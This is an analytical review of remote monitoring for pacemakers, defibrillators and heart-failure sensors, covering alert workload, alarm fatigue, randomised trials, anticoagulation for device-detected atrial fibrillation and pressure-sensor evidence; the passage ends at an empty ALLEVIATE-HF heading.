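The target of answering high-priority alerts within one business day rests on expert opinion. Ferrick and colleagues found no study that directly compared patients' outcomes at different response times. Their indirect evidence is that patients do better when devices transmit daily than when they transmit less often. *Management of clinical issues detected through remote monitoring* (Sheahen, O'hagan and colleagues, 2025) later gave separate advice on handling those issues, using a Delphi process (repeated rounds of expert voting).

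In a 2025 international survey, *Current practices in managing patients with cardiac implantable electronic devices*, 71% of the 428 people who answered a question about the 2023 advice had heard of it. Those who hadn't heard of it tended to work in smaller clinics.

### The Helsinki study

Helsinki University Hospital began systematically switching off unhelpful alerts at the start of 2023. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) reports the first year's results from 3,732 pacemakers, defibrillators and resynchronization devices. It excludes insertable monitors, which sent half of the alerts in the US data.

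The hospital kept alerts for batteries, leads, shocks and rapid pacing. It switched off atrial fibrillation alerts for patients with known atrial fibrillation who were taking medicine to prevent clots. For everyone else, the device sent an alert only after six hours of fibrillation. It also switched off alerts for short bursts of fast rhythm from the heart's lower chambers. The devices still recorded these events, and staff reviewed them in a scheduled yearly transmission.

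Each morning, nurses checked four makers' websites and dealt with every alert the same day. If an alert had no clinical relevance, they were to switch it off. If an alert's importance was unclear, they scheduled an extra transmission within one to three months, and the heart-rhythm specialist who had reviewed the alert looked at it again. Sane and colleagues preferred this to waiting for another alert, because a different doctor might review that one without noticing the earlier change.

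The clinic judged 57% of the 2,306 alerts that year not clinically relevant. The monthly rate fell by 44%, from 0.07 alerts per device in January to 0.04 in December. Most of the fall came from alerts that recurred within a month, which dropped by 75%, while new alerts dropped by 17%.

Some of the repeats may have been useful. Of the 296 alerts that led to an office visit or advice to seek emergency care, 119 were repeats of an alert from the previous six months. The share of alerts that led to a visit or such advice stayed the same through the year. If the clinic had removed only useless alerts, that share should have risen. Perhaps staff fixed problems before they could recur, or some useful alerts disappeared along with the rest. The monthly numbers are too small to tell which explanation is right.

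### Why the Helsinki study cannot establish safety

Among other checks for harm, Sane and colleagues reviewed the records of all 173 monitored patients who died during the year, at an average age of 79. Only 31 had sent an alert in their last six months. The clinic had changed the alert settings for 25 of these patients because they were in the final stage of palliative care and the alerts no longer mattered. The researchers linked none of the 173 deaths to a change of settings.

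This is weak evidence about other patients. Harm from a missed alert is hard to recognise in someone who is already dying, and finding no harm in 25 people is consistent with a true rate of about one in nine. The devices of most patients who died had sent no recent alert, but this is not very reassuring either, because a device cannot send an alert that the clinic has switched off.

The researchers also checked the hospital's system for reporting safety incidents. The heart and lung centre registered 55 incidents in 2023. Three concerned remote monitoring of heart devices, and the researchers attributed none of them to changed alert settings. But staff can report only the problems they notice, and they are unlikely to notice a problem if the alert for it is switched off.

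Other results were more encouraging. The share of scheduled transmissions that needed action stayed at about 11%, so problems did not seem to be building up unnoticed between transmissions. Few transmissions started by patients led to a visit, which suggests that patients were not having to report problems that alerts used to catch. The researchers also found no sign that delay harmed patients who came in because of a lead problem or a burst of fast heart rhythm.

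The study had no comparison group, and the researchers could not check every patient's record for hospital admissions that an earlier alert might have prevented. One year is also a short period, because a lead can take years to fail and heart failure can worsen slowly when a resynchronization device paces too little. Turning off alerts for short bursts of fast rhythm is a particular concern, since these bursts can be an early sign of a failing lead. But leaving those alerts on would have added a lot of work for staff, as the hospital's Abbott devices alone stored 5,687 such episodes in the year, more than four per patient.

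The results may also depend on this hospital's experienced nurses, a specialist who spent half of each working day on remote monitoring, and a yearly check of every device. A clinic that copied the settings without the checks would take a larger risk. Sane and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever run a randomised trial large enough to determine which alert settings are best and safest.

They suggest their approach could reduce staffing, since three and a half nurses covered almost 4,000 devices, whereas the consensus would call for about 11 staff. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the consensus figure includes insertable monitors, office visits and administrative work.

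### Evidence that staff stop responding

The research on alarm fatigue comes mainly from hospital wards. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications, most of them about nurses in hospitals and intensive care units. They describe a "crying wolf" effect, in which frequent false alarms make staff distrust the system and eventually ignore a real emergency. The studies they reviewed link alarm fatigue to delayed responses and burnout.

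Most of this work relied on nurses' self-reports. Sixteen of the 27 measurements in the review were questionnaires, and only a few studies timed how quickly staff responded. Michels and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies. The findings also conflict on who is most affected. For example, some studies found more alarm fatigue among experienced staff and others found less.

Failures around hospital alarms can kill. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) cites 98 serious alarm-related events, 80 of them fatal, recorded by the Joint Commission, a US hospital accreditor, from 2009 to 2012. It also cites an estimate that only 10% to 20% of ward alarms need any response. However, alarm fatigue did not necessarily cause all of the deaths. In another analysis cited in the review, human errors such as flat batteries,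 badly connected leads and poor communication accounted for 47% of monitoring incidents.

Applying these findings to implant clinics is an inference. A ward alarm interrupts a nurse and may need an answer within seconds, whereas an implant alert waits on a website until someone opens it. Overload in an implant clinic would therefore be more likely to cause a growing queue, hurried reading or wrongly dismissed alerts. Helsinki had such a queue in April 2023, when a staff shortage delayed the review of scheduled transmissions until May, but the shortage did not affect alerts.

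To detect alarm fatigue in an implant clinic, researchers would have to measure whether staff become slower or less accurate as alerts accumulate. The Perth and Helsinki studies counted alerts and what staff did about them, but did not measure this. In *Remote Monitoring Is Only as Safe as Its Response Pathway*, Awan and Raza (2026) similarly criticise a report on three children with heart implants for omitting the time from each alert to its review, and from review to treatment. In one case, the monitoring revealed a defibrillator shock that neither the teenage patient nor the family had noticed. A single doctor was responsible for assessing every alert, including false ones set off by crying or fever. Awan and Raza want future reports to include these response times, along with the number of false alerts and lost connections.

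### Patients who send their own data, and alarms they can feel

Patients also add to the workload by sending transmissions themselves. In Helsinki in 2024, they sent 2,268, or 28% of the total, according to *Patient-initiated transmissions in remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. Some were part of routine follow-up, such as connection tests. Of the 1,234 sent because of symptoms or for no known reason, 85% led to no action and 3.6% to an office visit.

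Four of these transmissions revealed something the device had missed. In one case, a patient's defibrillator failed to detect a persistent fast heart rhythm because the rhythm was slower than the device's detection limit. The clinic found it only because the patient sent a recording. Closer attention to alerts would not have helped in any of the four cases, because the device would not have sent one.

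To reduce unnecessary transmissions, the clinic began texting patients who had sent one without a known reason. It told them that their device was working and asked them to phone before sending another if they had new or clear symptoms. Transmissions without a known reason fell by 31%. Those prompted by symptoms fell by 30%, although the researchers had expected them to rise as more patients phoned first. The text may have discouraged some patients who had a real problem. Some transmissions recorded as having no known reason may also have come from patients with symptoms, because the clinic recorded them that way if the patient hadn't phoned beforehand.

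Some implants also beep or vibrate to warn the patient directly. In Helsinki, 44 transmissions led to an office visit, and three of these followed such an alarm. Two of the three led to replacement of the generator, the case that holds the battery and circuits, and the third needed no action. These numbers are very small, but they suggest that a patient who ignores the alarm could be left with a failing device. Clinic records of this kind include only patients who respond to the alarm, so they cannot show how many ignore it.

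Anxiety may explain some of the transmissions. Eleven patients sent ten or more each, almost all without heart symptoms. Their average age was 43, compared with 69 for the whole group, and seven of them had a defibrillator that sits under the skin outside the heart, a type that made up only 1.6% of the clinic's devices. Earlier research had found that patients send more transmissions when the system gives them no feedback. These patients may therefore have been looking for reassurance, but the researchers did not measure anxiety. Ferrick and colleagues report that several studies of remote monitoring found high patient satisfaction, but that patients in surveys felt they received less information than they would in person.

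### What each remedy risks

When a clinic switches off an alert, the device usually still records the event. Staff can find it at the next scheduled check, so switching off an important alert causes a delay, which in Helsinki could last up to a year. The checks are a safeguard, since about 150 scheduled transmissions in Helsinki led to an office visit in 2023. That is roughly half the number of alerts that led to a visit or emergency care.

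Reprogramming an insertable monitor can stop it from recording an event. If a clinic sets the monitor to ignore pauses in the heartbeat shorter than five seconds, it will not store a four-second pause, and nobody can look it up later. *Real-world use of insertable cardiac monitor remote programming* (Fareh, Nardi and colleagues, 2025) covers 697 European patients with Boston Scientific's monitor. Clinics reprogrammed 38% of the monitors within a year and made 39% of the changes remotely. The vast majority of changes made detection less sensitive. Afterwards, alerts from the reprogrammed monitors fell by a median of 78% and recorded episodes by 91%.

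Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway, because clinics tend to reprogram a monitor when it sends unusually many alerts. The study also did not check whether the new settings missed real arrhythmias. At least one of its authors worked for Boston Scientific.

Fareh and colleagues estimate that each monitor takes 7.1 hours of staff time a year, and that clinics could save 2.1 hours of that by dropping scheduled transmissions. Dropping them conflicts with the Helsinki approach, which relies on scheduled transmissions to catch what the alerts miss. A clinic that made its monitors less sensitive and also dropped the scheduled checks would have little chance of discovering that it had made the monitors too insensitive.

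A clinic can also pay an outside company to read its transmissions. The 67 US clinics in *Data deluge from remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices* (2023) used Octagos Health, which dismissed repetitive transmissions before the clinics saw them. Using the same company's data, Katapadi and colleagues found that for every 600 patients whose monitors had no AI filter, its technicians dismissed an average of 5,078 alerts a year as false or repetitive. They estimated that this took 956 hours, or 11.3 minutes per alert. Fareh and colleagues also used 11.3 minutes, an average for reviewing a transmission. Dismissing an obvious false alert probably takes less time, so both papers may overstate the savings.

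An outside service can make the same mistakes as an overworked clinic, and these may be harder to spot because the clinic doesn't receive the alerts the service dismisses. Ferrick and colleagues warn that an understaffed or inexperienced service may miss important transmissions. They advise leaving medical decisions to the clinic and telling patients that another company is involved. Using a service also gives one more organisation access to patients' data. A clinic could check the service's work by reviewing a random sample of the dismissed alerts.

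Hiring more staff hides no information, but it costs more. Using the consensus ratio, Lan and colleagues calculated that their 315 patients required almost one full-time post, at about 116,000 Australian dollars (77,000 US dollars) a year. Ferrick and colleagues report that many European clinics receive no payment for remote monitoring. Where payers cover it, they often pay for each check, so clinics have a financial reason to continue routine checks that rarely find anything. Ferrick and colleagues suggest paying a fixed amount per patient for a period such as a year, which would let clinics spend more time on alerts that need action.

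## Are patients with heart implants better off when they are monitored remotely?

Remote monitoring could safely replace routine clinic visits, which would save patients time and travel. It could also reveal problems early enough for treatment to prevent a death, a stroke or a hospital stay. The evidence for the first benefit is much stronger than the evidence for the second.

### Replacing clinic visits

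TRUST, a 2010 trial, randomly assigned 1,339 people with defibrillators to remote monitoring with daily automatic transmissions or to four clinic visits a year. According to Watanabe and colleagues, the monitored group made about half as many hospital visits and did not have more deaths, strokes or surgical procedures. Doctors responded to new arrhythmias after a median of one day, compared with 35.5 days in the other group. In At-Home, a later Japanese trial of 1,274 pacemaker patients, the monitored group safely went two years between visits.

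The Canadian VIRTUES trials tested remote follow-up without routine visits. ESC (2026), a press release from the European Society of Cardiology, reports the results. Researchers randomly assigned 1,115 patients with a pacemaker or defibrillator to remote-only follow-up or standard care for 18 months. In the remote group, a doctor reviewed the transmissions and sent patients messages about how their device was working. Both groups could still visit the clinic if a problem arose.

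Among defibrillator patients, 11.0% of the remote group and 11.2% of the standard group died, had a stroke, or went into hospital because of their heart or device. Among pacemaker patients, the figures were 6.1% and 7.4%. With remote care, the median time from an important event to a clinic's decision was one day longer for defibrillator patients and 3.25 days shorter for pacemaker patients.

VIRTUES tested for noninferiority, meaning that a new method is not unacceptably worse than the old one. Researchers choose a margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept, and then check whether the results rule out an increase that large. With a margin of five percentage points, the new method passes if the data are compatible with an increase of at most four points, but fails if they are compatible with an increase of six, even if both groups had the same number of events.

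Both VIRTUES trials passed, but ESC does not give the margins. If the two trials were about the same size, the defibrillator result would be consistent with a true difference of roughly five percentage points in either direction.

Standard care in VIRTUES could include remote monitoring, so VIRTUES did not compare monitoring with no monitoring. MedPath's *Remote Patient Management of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, a copy of the defibrillator trial's registry entry, describes standard care as remote checks every six months alternating with yearly visits. The trials therefore mainly show that many patients can do without routine visits if their devices are monitored. The defibrillator trial excluded people without a family doctor and those who went to a heart failure clinic more than once every six months, so its results may not apply to the sickest patients. The registry entry includes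 fainting and device-related emergency visits in the main safety outcome, but ESC's description includes neither.

Remote care in VIRTUES cost 77 Canadian dollars less per patient, mainly because of fewer visits. Larger savings would probably require fewer hospital stays. *Economic Evaluations of Algorithm-Enabled Remote Monitoring of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* (Daghash and Sagoo, 2026) reviewed ten evaluations of monitoring for people with heart failure or at risk of it. Favourable results often depended on assuming that monitoring prevents or shortens hospital stays, which most of the trials described below do not support.

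Remote monitoring has a clearer benefit for patients with insertable monitors, because these devices are used for diagnosis. *A randomized controlled trial of remote monitoring for cardiac implantable loop recorders* reports on 100 patients. The median time from an event to its diagnosis was zero days with remote monitoring and 40 days with office visits. Remotely monitored patients went to hospital because of an arrhythmia an average of 0.7 times, compared with 2.8 times for patients followed through office visits. Staff time and costs did not differ significantly.

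### Does closer monitoring prevent deaths?

TRUST and VIRTUES mainly tested whether remote care was safe. Three other trials, IN-TIME, MORE-CARE and REM-HF, tested whether it improved the health of people with heart failure, and their results conflict.

| Trial | Patients | Remote data | Comparison group | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST | 1,339 with defibrillators | Daily, automatic | Four clinic visits a year | No more harm, about half as many visits |
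| IN-TIME | 664 with heart failure | Daily, automatic | Standard care without remote data | 3.4% died within a year, compared with 8.7% |
| MORE-CARE | 865 with heart failure | Alerts for fluid build-up and fast atrial rhythms | Office visits | No fewer deaths or hospital stays |
| REM-HF | 1,650 with heart failure | Weekly, sent by patients | Usual care, with remote device checks at most every six months | 42.4% died or had an unplanned heart-related hospital stay, compared with 40.8% |

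*Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator* (Geller, Lewalter and colleagues, 2019) describes how IN-TIME worked. A central unit in Leipzig checked the data every working day and notified the patient's own hospital of problems. Doctors there contacted patients after a median of one day. Ten of the 333 remotely monitored patients died, compared with 27 of the 331 who were not remotely monitored.

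It is unclear how monitoring prevented deaths. The two groups had almost the same number of hospital admissions for worsening heart failure, 44 and 47, and the researchers did not systematically record changes in treatment. Two-thirds of the 1,225 notices from the central unit reported only that a device had sent no data for more than three days. Those notices led to 401 of the 641 contacts with patients.

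According to *Cardiovascular Implantable Electronic Devices Enabled Remote Heart Failure Monitoring*, doctors who phoned a patient used a standard interview to assess the patient's overall condition. A call about missing data could therefore have revealed a medical problem by chance. But only four of the 99 extra appointments followed a notice about missing data, so such discoveries probably explain little of the difference in deaths. With only 37 deaths in total, chance may have exaggerated the benefit. At least one author worked for Biotronik, which made the devices.

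REM-HF was larger and followed patients for a median of 2.8 years. *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices* (Morgan, Kitt and colleagues, 2017) found a hazard ratio of 1.01, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.18. A hazard ratio compares how fast events occur in two groups, and 1 means no difference. Remote monitoring is therefore unlikely to have reduced the rate of events by more than about 13%. The paper reports a figure of 40.8% for the comparison group, but its count of 347 events works out at about 42%, though the two groups were very similar either way.

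At each of nine English hospitals in REM-HF, a trained nurse or technician reviewed the weekly data for trends, without using heart failure alerts. Staff acted on the data of 73% of monitored patients, most often by phoning them. But they themselves changed the medicines of only 16%, and most patients were already taking the standard drugs.

How often devices transmit may explain part of the conflict. If a patient starts to deteriorate the day after a weekly transmission, staff will not see it for another six days. How doctors respond also matters. OptiLink, another heart failure trial, found no overall benefit. Its doctors received alerts by text message but rarely acted on them, and often late when they did, according to *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care*.

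Geller and colleagues suggest that IN-TIME succeeded partly because its patients were at higher risk. Morgan and colleagues agree that REM-HF's patients may have had milder symptoms, but consider the death rates similar. MORE-CARE might have missed a benefit because it enrolled only half its planned number of patients. Remote monitoring in that trial did reduce health care use by 38%, mostly through fewer office visits, according to *Updates in heart failure*.

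These trials differed in several ways, so we cannot tell which difference mattered. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* combines eight randomised trials with 6,329 patients. The risk of death was 10% lower with remote monitoring, but the plausible range was from 26% lower to 10% higher. IN-TIME's combination of daily data and a rapid, organised response may well save lives, but one trial with 37 deaths is too little evidence to establish that it does.

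Remote monitoring may also prevent unnecessary shocks. Watanabe and colleagues report that in ECOST, a trial of 433 defibrillator patients, 5.0% of the remotely monitored patients had an inappropriate shock over 27 months, compared with 10.4% of the others.

### Why monitored patients live longer outside trials

Studies that do not assign patients at random report much larger benefits. Geller and colleagues cite two sets of US records, each covering more than 140,000 patients, in which monitored patients had a 33% to 55% lower death rate. COMMIT-HF matched monitored patients with similar unmonitored ones, and 4.9% of the monitored patients died, compared with 22.3% of the unmonitored ones, according to *Telemedicine in heart failure*.

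Much of this gap may come from differences between the patients. People who keep a transmitter connected may also be more likely to take their medicines and attend appointments. Those who are frail, have dementia or live in unstable housing may find all of these things harder. Geller and colleagues add that doctors seem to use remote monitoring mainly for patients with a better outlook. Researchers can adjust for age and recorded illnesses, but their databases often lack the details needed for a fair comparison.

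*Clinical Outcomes on Remote Monitoring Compliance in Patients With Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* (Tan, See Tow and colleagues, 2025) followed 207 monitored patients in Singapore. Of those whose devices sent at least two scheduled transmissions a year, 6.9% died, compared with 15.4% of the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, but after adjustment the first group had a significantly lower combined rate of death or hospital admission for heart failure.

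The group that transmitted more also had a shorter median follow-up, 5.9 years compared with 7.1, leaving less time for deaths. Both groups sent similar numbers of unscheduled transmissions, which include the alerts. The group that transmitted more differed mainly in having about one extra scheduled check a year, which alone seems unlikely to halve the death rate.

Companies also use such comparisons in their marketing. Phillion reports in *Trial Shows Benefits to Improved Remote Monitoring* that Implicity, a monitoring software company, found better results with its own platform than with device makers' systems. Despite the article's title, the company analysed a database of 68,000 patients rather than running a trial, so clinics that bought the platform may have differed from the others in many ways.

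### Atrial fibrillation that only a device detects

Faster detection helps only if treatment does more good than harm. Implants often detect short, symptomless episodes of atrial fibrillation. In ASSERT, a study of 2,580 people with heart implants, 10% had such episodes within three months and more than half within four years, according to *Atrial fibrillation in stroke patients*. Patients who had episodes in the first three months had 2.5 times the risk of a stroke or a clot elsewhere in the body.

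The Danish LOOP trial tested whether looking for these episodes prevents strokes. It enrolled 6,004 people aged 70 to 90 who had no known atrial fibrillation but did have another risk factor, such as high blood pressure or diabetes. A quarter received an insertable monitor. According to *The impact of screening-detected atrial fibrillation and associated outcomes*, these patients were to start an anticoagulant, a medicine that prevents blood clots, if the monitor found an episode lasting at least six minutes.

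*Prevalence and Prognostic Significance of Bradyarrhythmias in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* reports that monitoring tripled the number of patients who were diagnosed and started treatment, but did not significantly reduce strokes. *Severity and Etiology of Incident Stroke in Patients Screened for Atrial Fibrillation* found no significant reduction in disabling or fatal strokes either, even among the 1,056 participants who had already had a stroke.

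One likely reason is that relatively few of the strokes came from clots formed in the heart, the kind that treating atrial fibrillation is meant to prevent. Most episodes of atrial fibrillation were also brief, according to *Atrial fibrillation burden and oral anticoagulation*. LOOP does not rule out a modest benefit, and it did not test whether treatment works better in people with longer episodes.

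Two later trials tested the medicines directly in people whose implants had detected fibrillation. In NOAH-AFNET 6, 2,536 patients received either edoxaban or a placebo, with aspirin for some in the comparison group. The researchers stopped the trial early, after a median follow-up of 21 months, because of bleeding and because a clear benefit looked unlikely. *Active Monitoring for AtriaL FIbrillation (AMALFI)* gives a hazard ratio of 0.79 for strokes caused by a blocked artery, but the plausible range was 0.45 to 1.39. Major bleeding roughly doubled.

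The ARTESiA trial compared apixaban with aspirin in patients whose episodes had lasted between six minutes and 24 hours. Watanabe and colleagues report that apixaban reduced strokes and clots elsewhere in the body by 37% and increased major bleeding.

Suppose that, of every 1,000 people with device-detected fibrillation who take no anticoagulant, 12 have a stroke and 10 have a major bleed each year. If apixaban cut strokes by 37%, it would prevent four or five a year. At the rates in NOAH-AFNET 6, edoxaban would cause 11 extra major bleeds a year and prevent two or three strokes, a reduction that could be due to chance. Without either drug, 988 of the 1,000 would have had no stroke that year.

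For many patients, this would be overdiagnosis, the correct detection of a condition that would never have harmed them. But counting strokes and bleeds is not enough to decide on treatment, because a stroke often leaves permanent disability, while many people recover fully from a major bleed. Treatment may therefore still be worthwhile for someone with a high risk of stroke.

*Practical Recommendations for Anticoagulation in Patients With Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) groups device-detected episodes of atrial fibrillation by length. Episodes under five or six minutes appear to add no risk of stroke. Those lasting between six minutes and 24 hours roughly double the risk, and those over 24 hours carry almost as much risk as fibrillation diagnosed in the usual way.

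Doctors estimate a patient's stroke risk with the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which gives points for age, previous strokes and other conditions. According to the paper, treatment for the middle group starts to do more good than harm at a score of about 4 or 5, compared with 1 or 2 for ordinary atrial fibrillation. This threshold comes from observational studies and later analyses of trial data. Brazil's national guideline, *Diretriz Brasileira de Fibrilação Atrial* (2025), describes the benefit as not yet fully established and notes that NOAH-AFNET 6 stopped too early to reliably detect a protective effect against stroke.

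The stroke patient with a ten-minute episode is in the middle group. His earlier stroke gives him two points. If he is also between 65 and 74 and has high blood pressure, his score is 4, and the case for treating him is stronger than for someone who has never had a stroke.

It is also uncertain how often these episodes directly cause strokes. Watanabe and colleagues cite research in which implants had recorded no fibrillation during the 30 days before a clot. In some patients, fibrillation may be a sign of wider heart and blood vessel disease that causes strokes in other ways. Watanabe and colleagues also cite a trial in which patients started and stopped anticoagulants according to how much fibrillation their implants recorded. This made no difference to strokes or deaths.

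### Patients whose devices stop transmitting

Gaps in monitoring are common even in trials, where patients receive extra support. In IN-TIME, 241 of the 333 monitored patients had at least one gap of more than three days. In REM-HF, only 58% of patients sent data in at least three-quarters of the weeks over the first six months, and 62% did over two years.

Gaps seem to be more common in ordinary care. At the Singapore hospital, 350 of the 561 patients on the register had no remote monitoring. Of the 207 monitored patients whom Tan and colleagues studied, 72% had fewer than two scheduled transmissions a year.

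Patient motivation was probably not the only cause, because the results varied widely by manufacturer. About 60% of patients with a Biotronik device met the target of two a year, but only 14% of those with an Abbott device did. Biotronik's system transmits automatically every day. According to Watanabe and colleagues, leadless pacemakers and some older pacemakers from other makers send data only when the patient starts a transmission. These devices cannot send an automatic alert, even with a good connection.

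A clinic that receives no alerts cannot assume that a patient is well, because a disconnected device cannot report a problem. Clinics therefore need a separate warning for lost connections and someone to follow it up. Watanabe and colleagues advise patients to keep their contact details up to date and to tell the clinic before a long trip or hospital stay.

Trials provide little evidence about people who cannot stay connected. REM-HF, for example, excluded anyone unable to use the equipment or understand English. For these patients, replacing clinic visits with remote checks could mean that nobody checks the device, so the reassuring results of TRUST and VIRTUES do not apply to them.

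### Changing a pacemaker's settings remotely

Remote monitoring cannot replace every visit as long as staff need to adjust devices in person. Some older implants also cannot automatically measure how much energy they need to pace the heart. The VIRTUES defibrillator trial excluded patients who depended on pacing and whose device could not reliably check that its pulses were making the heart beat.

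An expert elsewhere can help staff at a clinic near the patient's home, as with the remote support of Biotronik devices. According to MedPath, the VIRTUES researchers planned to use a system called RemoteView for this. The patient avoids a long journey, and a health worker is present if a new setting causes dizziness or fainting.

Researchers in China have begun to test remote reprogramming more directly. In August 2026, a team from the Third People's Hospital of Chengdu presented the first results of CIED-CARE, a multicentre noninferiority trial listed in ESC's *Remote interrogation and reprogramming of CIEDs* (2026). Each patient serves as their own comparison, so the trial can show whether a remote session produces the same measurements and settings as one in person, but it is poorly suited to detecting rare or delayed harm. For that, researchers would need to assign separate groups to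 remote and in-person programming and follow them for months or years.

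## Can implants warn of heart failure early enough to prevent it?

In the REM-HF trial, staff checked each week's device data for worrying trends, but patients did no better than those receiving usual care. Newer systems send an alert when several measurements suggest that fluid is building up, as it does before a heart failure crisis. An alert can prevent a hospital stay only if someone acts in time and the treatment suits the cause of the alert.

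### How fluid builds up before symptoms

A failing heart cannot pump out all the blood that returns to it. Pressure rises in the upper left chamber and backs up through the lungs into the lung artery. The kidneys receive less blood and respond by retaining salt and water, which gives the heart even more fluid to pump. Eventually the pressure forces fluid out of the blood vessels into the lungs and legs, and the patient becomes breathless or notices swollen ankles. *Physician-directed patient self-management in heart failure using left atrial pressure* (Meerkin, Perl and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a process of days to weeks, with symptoms often the final step.

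Implants can measure several changes along the way, but each of them can have another cause.

| Signal | Change as fluid builds up | Another possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Lung-artery pressure | Rises | Lung disease |
| Electrical resistance of the chest (impedance) | Falls, because fluid conducts better than air | Swelling around a new implant |
| Breathing | Becomes faster and shallower | Pneumonia |
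| Heart sounds | An extra third sound grows louder | A leaking heart valve |
| Night-time heart rate | Rises | Fever |
| Activity | Falls | An injury |

Pressure is the most direct of these measures, but it requires a dedicated sensor. A defibrillator can collect most of the others with parts it already has.

### How a score turns several signals into one alert

OptiLink, the trial in which doctors rarely acted on text-message alerts, relied on chest impedance alone. Calvanese and colleagues think this is partly why the trial showed no benefit, because a single signal is a poor guide to fluid buildup. Device makers now combine several signals.

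HeartLogic's index normally triggers an alert at 16. Suppose a woman's heart beats a little faster at night, her breathing quickens slightly and her chest impedance dips. Each change alone could be trivial, but together they might raise her index from 5 to 17. According to Calvanese and colleagues, an index above the threshold indicates a higher risk of a heart failure event within about 34 days.

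Biotronik's HeartInsight combines the patient's medical background with trends in seven measurements. It sends an alert only after three transmissions in a row score at least 45, which prevents one odd reading from causing an alarm but delays alerts somewhat. Medtronic's TriageHF sorts patients into low, medium and high risk.

These alerts are forecasts, so experts cannot check them against a heart trace. Researchers count an alert as false if no heart failure visit or hospital stay follows. In ordinary care, a correct alert can therefore be counted as false if a clinician responds with a diuretic and prevents the predicted event. The most reliable studies avoid this by hiding the alerts from everyone until the study ends.

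*Results of the Precision Event Monitoring for Patients With Heart Failure* (Sauer, Stolen and colleagues, 2025) reports on PREEMPT-HF, a study of the HeartLogic index that followed 2,155 people with defibrillators at 103 sites for a year. The index crossed its threshold before 78.3% of heart failure hospital stays and outpatient visits, with 1.18 false alerts per patient per year. Calvanese and colleagues give a lower sensitivity, about 70%, from earlier research.

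A clinic with 100 such patients would receive about two false alerts a week, which alone is unlikely to cause alarm fatigue. But heart failure crises are also uncommon. At that rate of false alerts, the patients in PREEMPT-HF would have had about 2,500 in the year, or about ten for each of their 243 hospital stays for heart failure. Counting outpatient visits too would improve the ratio, and some of the "false" alerts may have reflected real fluid that cleared without help. Even so, a clinician who treated every alert would mostly be treating people who were not about to go into hospital.

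Nobody has established what the treatment should be, according to *Decongestive treatment adjustments in heart failure patients remotely monitored*, by Calvanese and colleagues. The paper reviews MANAGE-HF, a study of 200 patients in which clinicians assessed HeartLogic alerts within three days. They most often raised the dose of a diuretic, but practice varied widely between centres. Hospital stays for heart failure fell by 67% compared with the period before the study. But people often join such studies after their condition has worsened, and many would have improved anyway.

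### Trials of pressure sensors

Researchers have tested lung-artery pressure more thoroughly than any combined score. CHAMPION, published in *The Lancet* in 2011, enrolled people who had class III heart failure, in which even light activity causes symptoms, and had been in hospital for heart failure in the past year. Every patient received a CardioMEMS sensor, but clinicians could see the readings of only half of them. GUIDE-HF (2021) used the same approach in a broader group, including people with milder symptoms. In MONITOR-HF (2023), a Dutch trial, only half the patients received a sensor.

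| | CHAMPION | GUIDE-HF | MONITOR-HF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 550 | 1,000 | 348 |
| Did patients know their group? | No | No | Yes |
| Main result | About 30% fewer heart failure hospital stays in six months | 12% fewer deaths and heart failure events, not statistically significant | Quality of life about 7 points better on a 100-point scale |
| Funding | CardioMEMS, the original maker | Abbott, the current maker | Partly Abbott |

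MONITOR-HF also found 44% fewer heart failure hospital stays among patients with a sensor. But these patients knew they had one, and people may rate their health more highly when they know someone is checking on them every day. The doctors also knew who had a sensor, which may have influenced their decisions to send patients to hospital, since those decisions are partly a matter of judgement.

In the CHAMPION trial, clinicians knew which group each patient was in, but patients did not. The company's nurses also sent treatment suggestions only for patients in the monitored group, so some of the benefit could have come from expert attention rather than the pressure readings. The FDA was slow to approve the device. Its summary, *CARDIOMEMS HF PRESSURE MEASUREMENT SYSTEM* (2014), lists meetings of outside advisers in December 2011 and October 2013, before approval in May 2014.

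The argument over GUIDE-HF is about whether to count results from the Covid-19 pandemic, which began during the trial and kept many people away from hospitals. Over the whole trial, the data were compatible with anything from 26% fewer events to 5% more. In the months before the pandemic alone, the reduction was 19% and just reached statistical significance. There is a reasonable case for excluding the pandemic months, when patients and clinics behaved abnormally, but the evidence that the sensor's effect changed in that period was weak, and a benefit that depends on leaving out part of the data needs confirmation.

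The FDA nevertheless approved CardioMEMS for people with milder heart failure in February 2022. Abbott (2022) cited GUIDE-HF as supporting evidence, writing that the trial "suggested" a reduction in hospital stays. NEJM Clinician, a journal's commentary service for doctors, describes the results of CHAMPION and GUIDE-HF as inconsistent.

Combining trials gives clearer evidence for patients whose hearts pump weakly. *Personalized Intervention Strategy Based on a Risk Score* (Kahwash, Zile and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis of 1,350 such patients from CHAMPION, GUIDE-HF and LAPTOP-HF, the last of which tested a sensor in the heart's left upper chamber. Monitoring reduced heart failure hospital stays by 36% (plausible range 24% to 45%) and deaths by 25% (1% to 43%). The reduction in hospital stays is fairly convincing despite the imperfect blinding, but the reduction in deaths could be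 very small. Neither figure covers patients whose hearts pump normally but fill poorly, who make up a large share of people with heart failure.

In August 2026, the European Society of Cardiology strengthened its advice on pressure monitoring for class III patients from "may consider" to "should consider", according to a company statement carried by Hodson (2026), in *Abbott Technologies Included in Updated ESC Heart Failure Guidelines*. Less evidence supports a rival sensor, Cordella. *Seated Pulmonary Artery Pressure Management in Patients With Heart Failure (2026)* reports 0.36 events per patient in a year among 456 people, compared with a target of 0.70. The study had no comparison group, so the result depends on whether 0.70 was a fair estimate of the rate without the sensor.

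A pressure reading helps only if clinicians act on it. At Corewell, a US health system, staff review the pressures daily and adjust medicines until the patient reaches a target, generally a mean lung-artery pressure below 30 millimetres of mercury, according to HMP Global Learning Network's *Beyond Symptoms*. They also write a personal action plan for later changes. In CMS's *National Coverage Analysis (NCA) Proposed Decision Memo*, US Medicare officials wanted studies of these sensors to specify such medication protocols in advance and to count the resulting medication changes and patient contacts.

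### ALLEVIATE-HF

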